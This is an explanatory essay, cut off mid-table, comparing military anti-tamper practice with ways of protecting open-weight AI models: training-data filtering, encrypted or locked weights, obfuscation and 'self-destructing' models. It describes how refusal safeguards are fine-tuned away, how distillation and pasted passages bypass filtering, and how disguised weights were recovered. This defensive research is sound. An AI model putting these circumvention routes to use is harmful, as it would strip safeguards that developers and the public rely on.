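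Removing examples of abuse from the training data may even make a model worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge has a similar effect by teaching their models to decline medical questions. The model trained with individual medical words removed learned this better than the unfiltered model did, but the model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones fairly easily, but finds it much harder to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of familiar words.

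For narrow topics, one likely reason is that related material teaches much of the same thing. But in the protein experiments, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the data, the medium-sized model they examined got worse mainly at those families. A narrow filter can therefore work if little of the remaining data can substitute for what it removes.

### The case for withholding

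The argument that leaving a capability out gives the strongest protection goes like this:

1. Someone who holds an object and has enough time can change anything in it, including its locks.
2. If the capability is disabled, they only have to defeat the lock.
3. If the capability is absent, they have to bring in whatever is missing.
4. Bringing it in is harder than defeating a lock.

It is hard to dispute that someone who holds an open-weight model can change anything in it. The record of refusal safeguards also supports the claim that a safeguard is easy to remove when the model still has the knowledge it was meant to block.

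A capability that is absent from a model must, by definition, come from outside, but a developer has to know that it really is absent, and filters make mistakes. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the words in their training data and found that even a small rise in errors made a good filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor filter by removing more text and training a larger model, but this somewhat weakened the abilities they wanted to keep.

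*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another way to cope with errors. The method steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, which the developer can then delete. Unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject mostly changed the same weights, so deleting those weights also removed some of the knowledge that labelling had missed. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues point out that with such methods, one round of training can also produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The reduced model would be much like an export version of a weapon.

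The most important claim is that adding a missing capability is harder than defeating a lock, and whether that is true depends on what is missing. A country that wanted the radar left out of its MiG-23s needed an electronics industry or another supplier, while someone who wants viral proteins in a protein model needs a public database and less than $80. Withholding a capability therefore protects it only to the extent that the missing part is hard to get. Restoring a capability to a model also becomes cheaper once anyone has done it, because they can publish the restored model, whereas a country that fits a better radar to one aircraft still has to buy another for the next.

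The holder may not need to change the weights, because a person can supply the missing information by pasting a document into a question or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the unwanted biology and tested their models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding the protection that scrambles a finished model's processing largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by supplying the passage.

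O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is persuasive when the answer is a single fact, but less so when the person needs help understanding 20 papers and applying them to a particular problem. A test in which the passage contains the answer cannot measure how much a filtered model would help with that.

Useful and dangerous knowledge also overlap. An engineer fixing a software flaw needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and the same explanation would help the attacker. Casper and colleagues list attack and defence in cybersecurity as an unsolved case for this reason. Filtering out such explanations would make the model less useful to defenders, while attackers could use a different model. Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is hard to get right when the concern is the misuse of valuable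 knowledge.

Filtering out one subject also weakens a model's knowledge of related subjects, even when the two are easier to separate. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, ordinary document filtering made correct answers to medical questions less likely, as intended, but it also reduced them for biology questions by about a third as much on the same scale. Buyers of export weapons accept a comparable loss, since an export tank protects its crew less well against everyone, including enemies the seller would like them to defeat. An arms seller can offer different versions to different buyers, whereas the developer of an open model publishes the same version for hospitals, students and criminals.

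A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of training data, none of which stated it outright. A filter that checks documents one at a time could approve every piece. The protein experiments offer a limited example. Further training on data the filter had allowed restored part of the lost ability to predict mutations in viruses, though it helped the filtered model less than it helped an unfiltered one.

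So far, contrary to this objection, filtering has generally had a larger effect on bigger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from a handful that a user supplies. They take some comfort that such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject. This reasoning would give a monitoring system more chances to detect the problem, but only if the developer runs the model.

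## Hiding how it works: coatings, encryption and locked weights

A missile that has to fly through jamming must carry its anti-jamming software, so its designers cannot omit it as they could omit a radar from an export fighter. They can, however, try to keep whoever captures the missile from learning how the software works. Obfuscation, encryption and access control all serve that purpose, but each relies on keeping something different secret.

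Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to follow. It is like adding hundreds of pointless steps to a recipe. A cook who follows the recipe still gets the dish, but a rival would struggle to see which steps matter. Obfuscation uses no key, and the secret is still in the program's text.

Encryption uses a long number, called a key, to scramble a program or data so that it is useless until someone with the key unscrambles it. Only the key has to stay secret, so the owner could safely hand out the scrambled file.

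Access control checks whether a person may use something, as when a phone requires a secret PIN. Unless the phone also encrypts its contents, anyone who gets around the check can read them.

### Coatings and encrypted software

GAO's 2004 audit gives two general examples of military techniques, encrypting software instructions and putting a thin opaque coating on microelectronic components. The coating makes the components hard to remove or dissect without doing great damage. A programme can use both by encrypting the critical data on a chip and then coating the chip. Huber and Scott recommend combining techniques in layers because no single one is foolproof.

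The coating makes the data harder to reach, and encryption makes it useless without the key. If enemy engineers get an intact memory chip out of a missile and the software on it is encrypted, they have only a long string of meaningless numbers. Guessing a long modern key is hopeless, so they will look for the key instead.

A missile has to work by itself within seconds of launch, with nobody there to enter a key. It therefore has to carry the encrypted software, the circuit that decrypts it and the key, which may be only a few centimetres from the software. Encryption reduces the secret that the owner has to protect inside the missile from a large program to a number that fits on one chip.

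That helps, because engineers can protect one chip much more heavily than a whole missile, and can design it to erase the key if it detects an intrusion. But the processor has to decrypt the instructions before it can run them, so the readable software exists somewhere inside the missile whenever the missile is working.

A laptop with an encrypted disk avoids this problem because its owner remembers the password. A thief who steals the laptop while it is switched off cannot read the disk. However, the laptop is unusable until the owner enters the password, so a device that has to work unattended cannot be protected this way.

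### Locks whose code is kept elsewhere

Unlike most weapons, a nuclear weapon is meant to work only after a distant authority has decided to use it, so that authority can keep the code that unlocks it.

In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons in Europe for its own forces and those of its NATO allies. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to President Kennedy from the Berlin crisis of 1961, describes a combination lock then under development. Nobody would be able to fire a warhead without opening its lock, and the American custodians would receive the combination only after an authorized person had approved firing.

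Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for US forces, in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memorandum from the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four things such a lock might achieve, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. stopping one deranged individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
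3. stopping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or battle
4. making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably give decisive protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because someone who has seized a weapon can work on the lock itself, even if the code is kept in Washington.

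Later official descriptions are similarly careful. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says that these locks, called permissive action links, "delay" unauthorised people from achieving a detonation. It lists them alongside other measures such as guards, American custody of weapons meant for allies, and separate storage of critical parts. U.S. Air Force doctrine also lists the locks among its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

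This kind of lock controls use but doesn't hide the design. It suits a nuclear weapon, because the worst outcome is that someone sets it off. It would do much less for Huber and Scott's missile, because the enemy wants to read its software and doesn't need to fire it.

### How secure chips have fared

Like missile designers, banks and television companies have to protect secrets in hardware they no longer control, because for decades they have sent customers cards that contain secret keys. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reviewed how well the chips in such cards had protected the secrets stored on them.

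The main question, in their view, is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks used a tamper-resistant module to check customers' PINs, and someone with occasional access to it could have extracted its keys. The banks did not worry much about this because they kept the modules under observation in computer rooms and controlled service visits. A pay-television company cannot supervise its cards this way, since it posts them to anyone who subscribes.

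Anderson and Kuhn sort attackers into three classes, which they took from engineers at IBM:

| Class | Who they are | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Clever outsiders | Have limited knowledge of the system and moderately good equipment; usually look for an existing weakness |
| II | Knowledgeable insiders | Have specialised training and often very good tools; may have access to most of the system |
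| III | Funded organisations | Can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a system in depth and design new attacks; may hire class II attackers |

A state that captures a missile is in class III, but an attacker in class I broke Dallas Semiconductor's DS5002FP, a chip from a series that a European government agency for signals security had described as the most secure processors on general sale. The DS5002FP kept its software encrypted in external memory and stored the key on the chip, which could erase it. One version also had a protective coating.

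Kuhn defeated the chip in a student laboratory in less than three months, with an ordinary personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. His attack exploited the way the processor and its memory worked together, without breaking the cipher or getting through the coating. The chip's designers and evaluators had apparently not considered this interaction.

The number of copies an attacker can get also matters. A Cambridge laboratory worked out the design of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and Anderson and Kuhn report that such work usually took about six chips to get right. A pay-television pirate can buy more cards, while an army with one captured missile has to be careful with it. That advantage for the original owner disappears as more systems are lost, so the programme that told GAO it had lost about 30 in operations could not have counted on it.

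Anderson and Kuhn advise designers to make sure that breaking a few devices does not ruin the whole system. A bank can do this by giving every card its own key, so that a thief who breaks one card can rob only one account. Separate keys help a missile designer less, because every missile carries the same software and an enemy needs only one missile's key to unlock it.

A senior government agency official who read a draft of the paper agreed that designers cannot keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". This is one anonymous opinion from 1996. Chips have since become far smaller and more complex, and their makers have learned from attacks like Kuhn's.

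Later results have not been much more reassuring. The modern product closest to Kuhn's target is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is supposed to hide programs and data even from whoever runs the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that their attack, TEE.fail, had extracted keys from current Intel and AMD versions with equipment costing less than $1,000. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

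Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attackers who have physical access to the hardware. That is a reasonable limit for a server in a guarded data centre, but an opponent with a captured device always has physical access.

### What mathematics allows

A program that anyone could run and examine but nobody could understand would need no physical barrier. Cryptographers have considered this idea since at least 1976. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2001) defines it precisely and proves that no general method can achieve it.

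One ideal for program obfuscation is a "virtual black box", which is like a sealed box with one slot for questions and another for answers. An obfuscated program meets this ideal if someone who has its full code can't efficiently work out anything more than someone who has only the sealed box.

A simple version of the proof uses two programs that both contain the same two long random numbers, a and b:

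C(x) = b if x = a, and 0 otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise

The first program takes a number. The second takes another program, P, runs it on a and checks whether the answer is b.

Someone with obfuscated copies of both programs can feed the copy of C into D and will get 1, because obfuscation must leave C doing the same job. If they have only two sealed boxes instead, they have no code for C to feed into D. They could type numbers into C's box, but unless they happen to enter a, they will see only zeros and cannot tell C from a program that always gives 0.

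However the obfuscator scrambled the two programs, the person with the code has therefore learned something that the person with the sealed boxes could not. Barak and colleagues also combined the two programs into one and showed a stronger result. For some programs, anyone with a working version can efficiently recover the original code, while someone with only the sealed box cannot learn even one chosen bit of it.

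Barak and colleagues concede that their example is somewhat contrived. It shows that no single method can hide how every program works, but it may still be possible to hide how some programs work. The proof does not show whether those include a missile's software or a language model.

They also proposed weaker goals, and one of these has turned out to be achievable. Take two ways of calculating the same thing:

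(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

If two programs give the same output for every input, a programmer can pad the shorter one until they are the same size. After indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of the two the programmer started from, so the choice of method stays hidden.

This guarantee is weaker than a missile designer would like, because it does not ensure that a particular key or algorithm stays hidden. It compares the obfuscated program with other programs that do the same job. If one of similar size does not reveal the secret to anyone, the obfuscated program will not reveal it either. But if every program that does the job reveals the secret, obfuscation does not help.

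In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) describe building such an obfuscator on three mathematical assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. Earlier attempts had relied on new assumptions, many of which proved false. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break their construction, and they list its efficiency as an open problem.

Obfuscation is still very inefficient. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a more efficient method but still describes the field as "far from practical". One 2026 goal in *Machina iO*, the roadmap of PSE, a research group linked to the Ethereum cryptocurrency, is to obfuscate programs that take at least 64 bits of input, which is about eight characters of plain English text. A language model may read thousands of words at once and uses billions of weights to process them.

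Programmers can also hide how a program works with quicker methods that have no proof of security, but these have a poor record. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest received 97 programs hidden this way, and that other participants broke every one before the contest ended.

### What a perfectly hidden program would still give away

Even when a device's inner workings are perfectly hidden, an opponent can sometimes learn enough by testing how it responds. An enemy with a captured missile seeker could test it in a laboratory against different kinds of jamming and record which ones worked. This would be slower than reading the software, but it could produce the same countermeasure.

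Most misuse of a language model also requires only running it. A fraudster can use a model that will write a convincing fraudulent email without knowing how it works, so hiding the weights does not prevent the fraud.

Hiding the weights makes more difference when the model refuses requests, because the holder needs the weights to fine-tune the refusal away. A holder who could only ask questions would have to get past the refusal with clever wording, as users of closed models do, though with unlimited attempts and nobody watching. Perfect hiding would at least close the easiest route to removing the safeguard, which is a stronger reason to hide weights than secrecy for its own sake.

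The holder could then try distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first. They would put many questions to the hidden model and use its answers as training examples. They could inspect and fine-tune the second model's weights freely.

A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, and it cannot copy answers that the original refused to give. It may still learn general abilities that make later fine-tuning on a dangerous subject easier. The developer of a closed model can notice an unusual volume of questions and cut the customer off, but someone who runs a hidden model on their own machine can question it as fast as the machine allows.

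### Encrypted and partly withheld weights

Anyone can read ordinary published weights. They are hard to understand, but this gives the developer little protection because a computer can calculate the changes for fine-tuning without anyone knowing what a single weight does.

To prevent fine-tuning by hiding the weights, a developer has to keep the person running the model from getting them in readable form. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format that could be part of such a system. It encrypts each table of weights with a separate key and works with common software for running models. Someone who copies the file without the keys cannot use it. However, an authorised user's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the developer has the same problem as the missile designer, and encryption alone does not keep the weights from the customer.

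Special hardware might protect a model's weights. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) arranges the options by how closely they tie a model to a physical object. The first encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models, to offer such an environment. The second ties the calculation to tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so the weights work properly only on the right chip. The third builds the weights permanently into the silicon.

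With the first option, the developer can require the hardware to prove what software it is running before it receives the key. If the hardware has to request the key each time it starts, the developer can also stop supplying it. That would restore some of the control that OpenAI had over GPT-4o and gave up with gpt-oss, and it resembles a nuclear lock in that someone else keeps the code. However, the model would stop working if the developer went out of business or lost interest.

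A model released this way is no longer open in the usual sense. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) lists what people can normally do with open weights: run them on different hardware and software, inspect and audit them, use them as a starting point for other models, and fine-tune them. Customers with encrypted weights lose most or all of these abilities. They keep one important benefit, because a model on their own premises lets them avoid sending private data to the developer. A hospital might find that worthwhile, but the model would be of little use to an academic who wanted to study it.

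The hardware also has to resist tampering by the customer. Gekker and colleagues drew up a list of AI security priorities with more than 20 experts. It ranks the use of trusted execution environments fourth in importance and the development of a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. Much of this interest comes from developers who want to stop thieves from stealing closed models. Unlike a thief, who has to break into a guarded building before attacking the chip, a customer would already have it.

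Running a whole model inside protected hardware can be slow, so some researchers protect only a small part. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI models on phones and similar devices, describes a method called NNSplitter that keeps about 0.002 percent of the weights in trusted hardware and alters the published copy so that it depends on them. Without those weights, and without any attempt to repair the model, accuracy fell to 10 percent. An opponent would try to repair it with further training, so the strength of the protection depends on how much training that takes.

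*Amulet* (2025) scrambles all the weights instead. The scrambled model runs on ordinary fast hardware, and the device uses its protected area only to prepare the input and recover the answer. The paper proves that the scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof does not cover a failure of the protected hardware, and the customer can still collect the answers.

Software-only methods have done worse. *SoK* reports that researchers defeated one, ModelObfuscator, by observing the software as it ran. A hidden model still has to do the right calculations when it runs, much as a missile's processor has to decrypt its instructions to execute them.

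Another software method shows how a claim of secrecy can fail. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, propose to publish a disguised version of a model that anyone can run, but only slowly. The disguise uses a Taylor series, which approximates a calculation f near a chosen point c by adding up simpler terms:

f(x) ≈ f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½f″(c)(x − c)² + …

The developer publishes numbers for the terms of the series in place of some of the original weights. Adding terms makes the model slower, by up to about eight times, so the free version is usable but unattractive for large-scale abuse. In tests, Wang and colleagues found that users could not reconstruct the weights by training on their own data.

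Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, tried a different attack and recovered the original weights. As with the Dallas chip, the protection had held against the attack its designers thought of. Yang and colleagues blame the lack of a precise security claim and suggest some. The simplest requires that, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

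probability (recovered weights ≈ original weights) ≤ ε

where ε is a number too small to matter. A stricter goal is that nobody can get the released model's answers with less computing than the release was meant to require. A method that meets the stricter goal also meets the simpler one, provided that recovering the weights would be cheap, because an attacker with the original weights could just run them at full speed.

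Yang and colleagues point out that preventing exact recovery of the weights is too weak a goal to be of much practical use, because an attacker may be satisfied with different weights that do the same job. Their stricter definition also limits the attacker's computing power, because otherwise the attacker could distil the released model into a faster one. No disguise can prevent that as long as the model gives useful answers.

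*Locking Pretrained Weights* proposes a lock that leaves the weights visible but is meant to make them expensive to fine-tune, while the model runs as well as before. Its designers assume that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works, as is standard in cryptography. The US military, by contrast, relies on keeping its anti-tamper techniques secret. The lock raises the cost of fine-tuning on any subject, so a law firm that wants a model to draft in its house style would also pay more.

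### A model aboard a captured drone

A drone with an AI model on board combines the two problems. The model's owner wants to keep it secret, as with a missile's software, but the secret is a file of weights.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. The agency identified the drone's computer as a small Chinese-made unit built around NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a module that anyone can buy. It also thought the drone navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

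Such a drone is useful partly because it can keep working when jamming cuts its radio link. It therefore cannot count on receiving a key from its owner in flight and has to carry everything it needs to run the model. Many of these drones also cost too little to justify the protection that an expensive missile might get. Engineers should expect the enemy to recover several of them, some in good condition.

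An opponent who extracted the model could test it on pictures of their own vehicles to see which ones it recognised and from what angles. They could also use the weights to calculate which changes to a vehicle's appearance would be most likely to confuse it. This calculation uses the same kind of slope as training, but the opponent adjusts the picture instead of the weights. If the weights were well hidden but the drone's computer still worked, the opponent could still show it pictures and watch the results, though this would take longer.

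The US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SABER in 2025 to build a team that tests AI-equipped military systems, including drones, against several kinds of deliberate attack. Such tests can show an owner how much an enemy would gain from a captured model. If a few painted panels can defeat the model, an enemy who discovers this weakness is a greater threat to the owner than one who copies the drone.

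Other files in the file store may be more valuable than the model. Pictures of the ground along a planned route could reveal where the owner meant to attack, and retraining the model would not undo that leak. The model may also be a public one that the drone's maker fine-tuned on military images. In that case the enemy already has most of it, and only the fine-tuning and the images used for it are worth hiding.

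The owner of a drone can also replace its model much faster than a missile maker can usually replace a seeker. If engineers retrain the model every few weeks and load the latest version before each flight, an enemy who needs two months to extract and study a captured copy will finish after that version is out of use. Some of what the enemy learns may still apply, since a retrained model often shares its predecessor's weaknesses.

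## Self-destruction: devices that erase themselves and models trained to fail

An owner who cannot hide a secret forever may try to destroy it before an opponent reaches it, even if that ruins the equipment. Engineers and AI researchers both call this self-destruction, but their methods have little in common.

| Method | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The crew destroys the equipment | People who are present, trained and have time | They are hurt or rushed, or do not know what matters most |
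| A timer destroys it | A clock, power and a means of destruction | The mechanism fails, or the owner still needs the equipment |
| A sensor detects interference and sets off a tamper response | A sensor, power and something the opponent cannot replace | An intruder avoids the sensor, or an accident sets it off |
| The equipment gradually stops working | A part that runs out | The part lasts too long, or the holder fits a new one |

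None of these protects a secret if the opponent has another copy of it. Burning a letter is pointless once someone has photographed it.

### The crew of the EP-3

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects electronic signals, over the South China Sea. The fighter broke in two and its pilot died. The EP-3 fell out of control from about 22,000 feet. Its 24 crew members prepared to bail out, then to ditch in the sea, but landed at a Chinese military airfield on the island of Hainan. China held them for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), the two governments disagreed about whether China had a right to inspect the aircraft.

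Two official American accounts are public. The Navy released a censored version of its investigation after a freedom of information request, and CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* describes the findings. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) also wrote a damage assessment in July 2001. The government has not declassified it, but The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2017 as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*.

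The crew threw classified material out of a hatch and smashed equipment with an axe and hard objects such as metal containers. After landing, they tore up some of the remaining papers and hid other material on the aircraft. The Navy's investigators thought it highly probable that China had obtained whatever the crew failed to destroy.

According to the leaked assessment, the crew threw most of the keys for encrypted communications out of the hatch, along with most of the data on electronic signals such as radar. Sensitive equipment for intercepting communications and a large amount of technical data and policy documents stayed on board.

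The two accounts differ on why so much survived. The Navy's investigators found no fault with the crew, who had very little time before landing and were probably still in shock. The damage assessment team thought the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and mostly blamed poor training. Both may be right, since a few minutes can be enough only for people who have rehearsed. The Navy's investigators themselves recommended regular destruction drills.

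The assessment team also found that the crew had no standard way to destroy computers and disks quickly, and that noise made it hard for them to communicate. They were carrying a lot of classified material the mission did not require, and the inventories were too vague to show exactly what was on board. An axe was also a poor tool, because much of what the Navy wanted to protect was now software, and a blow that wrecks a computer's case may leave a readable disk inside.

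China also got some of the encryption equipment, but that loss caused much less trouble. The equipment's designers assume that the armed forces will lose some of it, and the keys normally change every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key on the aircraft except a worldwide one for GPS. The assessment team rated the damage to American encryption as low and the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium, meaning that the United States could recover with a concerted effort.

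People far away provided the most successful protection when they switched to new keys, which made the captured ones worthless without the crew having to destroy anything. The assessment team wanted the Navy to plan for the loss of its eavesdropping equipment in the same way, and suggested encrypting the information on laptops.

### Sensors instead of people

A missile has no crew to destroy it, so its designers may build in a tamper response. Huber and Scott's general examples of anti-tamper techniques include self-destructing components, which damage themselves beyond reconstruction after use or when exposed to certain environments.

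A tamper response works best when the thing to destroy is very small, such as an encryption key. Erasing a key is far easier than destroying the papers, tapes, disks and bulky equipment that the EP-3's crew had to destroy.

A device that erases itself needs power when someone tampers with it, which may be years after it left the factory, and a sensor that reacts to what the intruder does. The Dallas chip could erase its key, but Kuhn's attack still succeeded. Laboratories certify some tamper-responding devices against published standards, but a sensor still covers only the kinds of tampering that someone anticipated.

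The owner's technicians also have to open the equipment. Huber and Scott warn that removing a cover at a repair depot may be difficult if doing so would set off an explosive. A device that erases a key will not injure anyone, but a mistake can still leave the weapon useless until someone reloads the key. The owner can give technicians a way to switch the response off, but an opponent could use it too, so the owner must also keep it secret.

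False alarms can cost more than captures. Suppose an army keeps 1,000 missiles for 20 years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of erasing its key by accident:

1,000 missiles × 20 years × 0.001 = 20 missiles disabled

If the enemy captures two missiles in that time, the army has disabled ten of its own for each one captured. A less sensitive sensor would cause fewer accidents but might miss a careful intruder. These figures are invented because the armed forces publish no real ones, but failure rates for self-destructing landmines and cluster munitions are public.

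### Landmines with a time limit

Some landmines blow themselves up after a set period so that they do not go on killing people when a battle is over. The aim is to protect civilians, not secrets, so governments have been willing to agree on numbers in public. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery:

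- After 30 days, no more than 10 percent may have failed to self-destruct.
- After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by other means, unless they are inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and keep civilians out of.

Each mine must also have a back-up, called self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery runs out permanently. The mine then stops working even if it never blew up, so self-destruction does not have to meet the second limit by itself.

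If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be there after 30 days, but no more than ten may work after 120. Assuming that none of the 1,000 blows up late, the back-up can fail in only 1 percent of them:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can therefore give a strong guarantee, as long as whatever stops the first does not also stop the second. A battery is a good back-up because it runs down whether or not the timer works.

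The protocol also covers anti-handling devices, a form of tamper response that goes off when someone disturbs a mine. It bans any self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device could still work after the mine itself had stopped working, since such a device could kill a deminer.

The limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines. Checking whether mines meet them in the field is much harder, as the 1991 Gulf War showed. US forces reportedly used about 118,000 self-destructing mines with a claimed failure rate of 0.01 percent, so about 12 should have been left. According to POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, which draws on a GAO report, a contractor clearing one of seven battlefield sectors in Kuwait found 1,977.

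Even if the other six sectors had contained none at all, the failure rate would have been about 170 times the claimed one:

1,977 ÷ 118,000 ≈ 1.7 percent

If each of the other sectors had contained as many, the rate would have been nearly 12 percent. The Department of Defense does not support these figures. In its reply to a draft GAO report, it complained that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded weapons and so made the mines look less reliable than they were. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) describes the effect of using these mines in the war as unknown in one of its headings.

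The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. A rate of 1.7 percent is far above what the Pentagon claimed, but it would be well within the 10 percent that the protocol later allowed for self-destruction. Checking the stricter limit would require finding out which of the remaining mines still worked, which is dangerous for clearance teams. A British minister said in Hansard (1994) that one company had found 146 self-destruct mines in the part of Kuwait it cleared. For safety, the company destroyed them where they lay without checking their condition, so the best evidence of whether the back-up had worked was lost.

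### The M85 bomblet

Cluster munitions provide more evidence on how tests compare with combat. They scatter many small bombs, called bomblets, that are meant to explode on landing. Israel has made at least two versions of the M85 bomblet, and Human Rights Watch notes that only the newer one has a self-destruct device in case it fails to explode. Before a 2008 treaty banned most cluster munitions, some governments hoped to exempt those with self-destruct devices, and the M85 became the standard example.

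About 1 percent of M85s failed in Norwegian tests in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), a study with the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a specialist consultancy, concluded that the failure rate in combat was probably about 10 percent. Norwegian People's Aid clears mines and supported the ban, so it was not neutral, but the Defence Research Establishment also found little support for a rate as low as 1 percent.

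Failure rates can differ greatly even between tests, depending on the conditions. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) notes that American rockets with a 23 percent failure rate had been chilled to −25°F before the test and had not been retested at temperatures like those in the Gulf.

Even a low failure rate can leave many unexploded submunitions. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s at Basra in Iraq in 2003, so a 1 percent failure rate would have left about 1,000 unexploded in and around the city. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* puts the number at roughly 40,000 for the same failure rate across all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006.

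Some of the failed bomblets were supposed to be harmless because they had never armed. Researchers put some of these, from Norwegian test firings, into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that 19.4 percent of the M85s exploded and that the tests destroyed 32 mixers. Negotiators of the 2008 treaty did not exempt bomblets just because they had self-destruct devices.

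The M85's reputation suffered because critics could compare its published failure rate of about 1 percent with what deminers found on the ground. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a missile's tamper response.

### Making a model hard to retrain

AI researchers borrowed the idea of self-destruction for models whose weights anyone can obtain. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model so that it remains useful for its intended tasks but is hard to adapt to a chosen harmful one, which they call task blocking. It succeeds if adapting the model to the harmful task has no advantage over starting from random weights.

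They measure what the published model is worth to that person by giving both starting points the same number of examples:

advantage = best score from the published model − best score from random weights

Starting from the released model should be no better than starting from scratch for a harmful task, but it should remain much better for useful tasks, since saving people that work is the main reason to publish a model.

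To train such a model, Henderson and colleagues repeat a short cycle:

1. Let a simulated attacker fine-tune the model on the harmful task for a few steps.
2. Measure how well the attacker did.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well.
4. Train the model on the useful task at the same time, so that it does not lose that ability.

They tried this on a miniature version of BERT, an early language model, using short professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

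After this training, the model learned the blocked task no better than one with random weights, even though each attacker could try 50 fine-tuning set-ups. An older method, which removes information from the model without simulating an attacker, made no noticeable difference. The protected model could still identify professions, but it had been trained to do exactly that. Henderson and colleagues left it to later work to test whether people could still fine-tune such a model for other useful purposes.

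"Self-Destructing Models" also describes the method's limits. A developer has to decide in advance which task to block and collect examples of it, which may itself be dangerous. Attackers would learn to overcome some of the techniques, and a developer might trust the protection too much. Despite the paper's title, the model in the experiment was only slow to learn the blocked task.

### Making a model break

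*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. SEAM relies on the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights.

For each weight, harmful examples give one slope and useful examples give another. Suppose that for a certain weight the harmful slope is 2 and the useful slope is −3. An attacker who fine-tunes with a step size of 0.01 changes that weight by −0.01 × 2 = −0.02. The model gets slightly better at harmful answers, but its error on useful ones changes by about −3 × −0.02 = +0.06, so it gets worse at those. Over all the weights, with h for the harmful slopes and u for the useful ones:

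change in useful error ≈ −(step size) × (sum of h × u)

In an ordinary model the two sets of slopes have a lot in common, because both kinds of example teach it to write fluent answers. Fine-tuning on one kind therefore does little damage to the other. SEAM trains the model until the slopes point in opposite directions, which makes the sum negative and the useful error rise. It does this by minimising three quantities together:

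total = unlearning + α × refusal + β × similarity of h and u

The similarity ranges from 1, when the slopes point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. The unlearning part makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The refusal part teaches the model to decline harmful requests, which also keeps the rest of the training stable. α and β set how much each part counts.

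Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. They used a classifier to score how harmful the answers were and four standard tests to measure general ability.

| Harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
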